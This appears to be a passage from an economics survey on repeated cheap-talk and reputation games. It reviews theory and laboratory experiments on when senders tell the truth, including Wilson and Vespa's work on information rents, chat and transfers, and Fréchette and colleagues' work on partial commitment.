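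The type with cost c₁ gets at most 0.3, because there is no more scrupulous type for it to imitate. This also limits the other types' payoffs, since the c₁ type could copy any of them and must not gain by doing so. A prosecutor with no scruples must therefore sometimes lie to judges who don't believe it. These lies don't lower its own payoff, but they would greatly lower a scrupulous type's. When c₁ is 0.5, Pei's conditions imply that such lies take up about 19% of the discounted total.

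Pei's formula gives the best equilibrium payoff, whereas the guarantee of Mathevet and colleagues covers every equilibrium. Pei also shows that no type follows the committed sender's random rule throughout. A prosecutor can get nearly the commitment payoff, but only by being more honest in some periods than in others.

Pei finds that a prosecutor without scruples can be worse off when judges think a very ethical type is possible. Pei calls a type ethical if it loses more than 1 from lying, so it would be honest even with a judge who believed everything. Mildly ethical types can then do better by imitating the very ethical one, so they rarely lie in equilibrium. This gives the unscrupulous prosecutor fewer chances to lie while still looking mildly ethical.

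#### Keeping one's word

In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), the long-lived player announces its own next action instead of reporting a fact. It first privately observes a shock to its payoffs and a signal of which actions will be feasible. An honest type does what it announced whenever it can, while an opportunistic type announces and does whatever it likes. Each short-lived opponent sees the current announcement and whether the player kept its word in the past. The paper gives conditions under which a patient player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for honesty.

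Such a reputation can fail to make every announcement credible because the record lists the times the player kept its word but not what it had promised. Opponents might therefore believe that only an opportunist would make a particular announcement, and a clean record could not disprove this. One broken promise also doesn't prove that a player is opportunistic, because an honest player sometimes cannot take the announced action.

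#### When receivers cannot check the past

The payoff a sender can guarantee by copying a rule-bound type also depends on what receivers see. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) considers receivers who observe the sender's past messages but not the states behind them. These receivers can learn how often the sender makes each recommendation, but not whether it makes them in the right states.

This can fail with the prosecutor who gets 2 for convicting an innocent defendant. Using the shuffle from the previous section, the prosecutor can accuse as often as the rule-bound type while accusing only innocent defendants. Judges then never learn which type they face. If they initially thought the rule-bound type was unlikely, they never have a reason to convict, and the prosecutor gets nothing.

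## Experiments on repeated cheap talk

Babbling is an equilibrium of every game discussed so far, including those that also have honest equilibria. Theory shows which payoffs two players could reach but not which they will reach. Experiments give some evidence on that, but most of it comes from pairs who meet only once.

### Too much truth in a single meeting

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports an experiment in which the sender learned a number and sent the receiver a message about it. The number was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action matched the number, and senders earned most when it exceeded the number by a certain amount, the bias, which Cai and Wang varied. No two participants played each other more than once.

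As the bias rose from 0.5 to 4, the correlation between the number and the action fell from 0.88 to 0.21. Less information got through when interests diverged more, as Crawford and Sobel predict. But at a bias of 4 the only equilibrium is babbling, so the correlation should have been zero. Senders exaggerated too little to hide the truth. When they sent the message 5, for example, the number averaged 3.25. Receivers believed too much of what they heard and averaged 65.8 points, although they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring the message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with the 29.5 they could have expected if receivers had done that. In a session of 31 rounds at this bias, Cai and Wang found no sign that people learned to play differently.

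Their explanation is that some senders simply tell the truth and some receivers believe them, while others try to exploit these people. About three quarters of the participants fitted one of these types. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, treat two findings from 25 years of such experiments as stylised facts: less information is transmitted as interests diverge, and behaviour does not match the predicted equilibrium.

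If people are this honest with strangers, one might expect a lasting relationship to make them more so.

### A repeated game with an honest equilibrium

Wilson and Vespa (2020) tested repeated cheap talk in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*. In each round a computer draws a good or a bad state with equal probability. The sender sees the state and recommends investing or not investing. The receiver then invests fully, partially or not at all, which earns the sender $3, $1 or $0, whatever the state. The receiver gets $3 for investing fully in a good state or not at all in a bad one, nothing for the reverse, and $2 for investing partially in either state. Their *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2019) reproduces the instructions, which call the three choices Left, Middle and Right.

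After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another, so δ was in effect 0.75 and a relationship lasted four rounds on average. Participants kept their role through 20 relationships, each with a new partner. Receivers learned the true state afterwards, so they could catch every lie.

The receiver invests fully only if the state is at least two thirds likely to be good. The sender always wants more investment, so in a single meeting the receiver ignores the advice and invests partially. Repetition could allow two better outcomes.

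| Play | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling, with partial investment every time | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Honest advice, which the receiver follows | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Honest advice, with partial investment in bad states | $2.00 | $2.50 |

Suppose that any departure from the agreed play leads to babbling. If the receiver follows honest advice, a sender who admits that the state is bad gets nothing now and expects $4.50 from later rounds. A sender who lies gets $3 now and expects $3 later, so honesty would be worthwhile only if δ were at least 6/7. If the receiver instead invests partially after a bad report, an honest sender gets $1 now and expects $6 later, for a total of $7, compared with $6 from lying. Wilson and Vespa call this payment for the truth an *information rent*.

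The receiver must be willing to invest partially after hearing that the state is bad, even though this earns $2 and not investing would earn $3. Giving up that dollar earns the receiver an extra $0.50 in each later round, or $1.50 in total in expectation. Both players' incentive constraints hold whenever δ is at least 2/3. This is a small example of what C2 allows, because C2 depends only on the receiver's average payoff.

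The payment matters even more in other games. Wilson and Vespa prove that a threat to babble cannot support honest advice that the receiver simply follows if the sender's payoff rises with the action at a diminishing rate and doesn't depend on the state, and the receiver's uninformed action is at least the average state. Patience doesn't help, because such a sender likes babbling at least as much as telling the truth.

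### Most people babbled

In the last eight relationships, senders were honest in only 26% of bad states. Receivers followed 25% of the recommendations to invest fully. They were right to be wary, because only 57% of those recommendations came in good states, well short of two thirds. When Wilson and Vespa instead gave participants a new partner every round, senders were honest in about 17% of bad states, but the difference from fixed pairs was not statistically significant.

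Wilson and Vespa also estimated the share of individual participants, rather than pairs, who followed each of several simple strategies. With fixed pairs, 57% of senders recommended investing whatever the state, and about two thirds of receivers babbled. Another 24% of senders were honest as long as the receiver paid the rent, but only 8% of receivers were willing to pay it, so most of these senders met receivers who would not. Another 14% of receivers followed honest advice and kept the whole gain for themselves.

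Neither side earned more by cooperating at the start. Senders who admitted to a bad state in the first round averaged $1.24 a round, and those who lied averaged $1.29. Receivers who responded to such an admission by paying the rent averaged $1.77, while those who didn't invest averaged $2.33. The comparison of receivers includes only 27 relationships in which the receiver paid, and people who pay may differ in other ways from people who don't.

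Another treatment tested whether honest senders were hard to recognise, since in a good state they send the same message as liars. Senders chose their message for each state in advance, and receivers saw both choices at the end of the round. Honesty in bad states rose only to 32%, and most participants still babbled.

Other experiments have also found that less information is transmitted than equilibrium allows. Vespa and Wilson (2016) studied cheap talk with several senders, where full revelation is generally an equilibrium, and found that information was usually transmitted only in part. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2022), experts who wanted to look well informed often misreported what they knew even where truth-telling could be an equilibrium.

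### Agreeing on a price for the truth

Two treatments made payment easier. In one, the receiver could transfer money to the sender directly. In the other, the pairs played twelve relationships as before and could then exchange free-form messages at the start of each of the last eight. All figures below are for those last eight.

| | Fixed pairs | With transfers | With chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports in bad states | 26% | 57% | 80% |
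| Full investment after a recommendation to invest | 25% | 47% | 83% |
| Recommendations to invest that came in good states | 57% | 69% | 83% |
| Full investment in good states | 28% | 52% | 86% |

Before the chats began, this group had behaved like the other fixed pairs. Once people could talk, 77% of conversations mentioned the rent arrangement, and receivers proposed it about as often as senders did. Only 7% mentioned honest advice that the receiver would follow. Relationships whose chats mentioned the rent were about 50 percentage points more likely to be perfectly efficient, but the pairs chose what to discuss, so mentioning it may not have caused the difference.

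Hardly anyone spelled out a punishment. One receiver who did used a trigger strategy with babbling as the threat, sending partner after partner the same promise to follow the advice until the first false recommendation, after which "I will just hit middle".

At least two pairs agreed on a different arrangement, in which the receiver would alternate between full investment and none whenever the sender reported a bad state. This gives each of them $2.25 a round. A sender with commitment would produce the same outcome by recommending investment in every good state and half of the bad ones. But at δ = 0.75 the agreement is not self-enforcing. When the receiver is due to invest fully in a bad state, complying is worth about $7.30 in total, while refusing is worth $9 even if the sender babbles from then on.

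Wilson and Vespa conclude that the pairs without chat failed to coordinate on how to share the gains from honesty. The chat data fit this, but chat may also help because people who have just promised to tell the truth dislike breaking their word. About 41% of conversations referred explicitly to honesty or truthfulness. The transfer treatment had no chat, so its smaller improvement is better evidence that the payment itself matters.

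Receivers don't always need to pay for honest advice. Wilson and Vespa ran two variants in which babbling gives players the lowest payoff that others can force on them, so no threat is harsher than the threat to babble. Senders were honest in 61% of bad states in one variant and 52% in the other, and the most common strategy among receivers was to follow the advice without paying.

Senders may hold out for a rent partly out of resentment. An honest sender whose receiver pays nothing earns half as much as the receiver. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) found that senders sometimes deceive receivers even when their interests do not conflict, and attributed this to senders who don't want the receiver to earn more than they do.

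The typical deal also resembles the compromise in Kivinen and Kuzmics's theory, in which players who can renegotiate never get close to the receiver's best outcome. But the experiment can't confirm that theory. The pairs talked only before play began, so they could not renegotiate after a lie, and at δ = 0.75 a threat to babble would not have supported the receiver's best outcome anyway.

### Commitment in the laboratory

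Senders in the chats could not commit to what they would say. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied how far senders could commit. According to slides by Frechette (2017), the sender first chooses a disclosure rule. With probability ρ, the rule determines the message. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and may send a different message. The receiver sees the rule but not whether the message came from it. The game is Bayesian persuasion when ρ = 1 and cheap talk when ρ = 0.

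In theory, partial commitment can be as good as full commitment. For example, the best rule for a prosecutor who values all convictions equally is to accuse every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. (This application is not in the paper.) If ρ is 0.8, the rule lapses in 20% of cases, and the prosecutor accuses everybody in those cases. The prosecutor can make up for this by announcing a stricter rule that accuses only two in seven of the innocent. Overall, three in seven innocent defendants are still accused, and the conviction rate is still 60%. This works as long as ρ is at least 4/7. Below that, no rule is strict enough, and the judge always acquits.

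Fréchette and colleagues also varied whether senders could lie. If senders can stay silent but cannot lie, receivers take silence as bad news, so a sender without commitment tends to reveal everything. A committed sender can avoid this by promising in advance to stay silent in some good cases too. More commitment should therefore produce more information when senders can lie and less when they cannot.

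Fréchette and colleagues found that participants responded to commitment in these opposite directions, but not by the predicted amounts. Some senders behaved as if their rule did not bind them, which the researchers call commitment blindness. These senders revealed too much when messages were verifiable. When messages were unverifiable, they revealed too little, failing to use the credibility that commitment gave them. This second error is the reverse of what Cai and Wang found without commitment, where senders revealed more in unverifiable messages than theory predicts.

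### Quotas and gradual disclosure

None of these experiments tests the mechanisms behind the two main results on repeated advice. Quotas are meant for receivers who never learn past states, but Wilson and Vespa's receivers did learn them. Their relationships also lasted only four rounds on average, which is far too short for quotas to work well.

Even with hidden states, Wilson and Vespa's game would be a poor test of quotas, which give no positive reason for honesty to a sender whose payoff ignores the state. Cai and Wang's payoffs would suit the purpose better, because their sender wants a higher action when the number is higher. Suppose the same two people played many rounds at a bias of 4, and the receiver held the sender to reporting each number equally often. Any reshuffling of the reports would then lower the sender's average payoff. Under the criterion that Renault and colleagues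 derive, very patient players could get close to 40.4 points for the sender and 110 for the receiver, compared with 29.5 and 71.6 from babbling. It is unknown whether receivers would think of policing frequencies, or whether senders would put up with it.

These experiments also draw a new state in every round, so none of them tests the gradual disclosure of a fixed fact. The two-period equilibrium in the piano teacher example would be the easiest version to run, but it requires senders to sort themselves at precise cutoffs. People who reveal too much in a single meeting are unlikely to be that exact.

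In the equilibrium where a patient sender reveals everything, the receiver must follow bad advice for many periods before hearing the truth. Wilson and Vespa's receivers only had to give up one dollar in a round where they had already heard the truth, and without a prior agreement only about one in twelve had a strategy of doing so.
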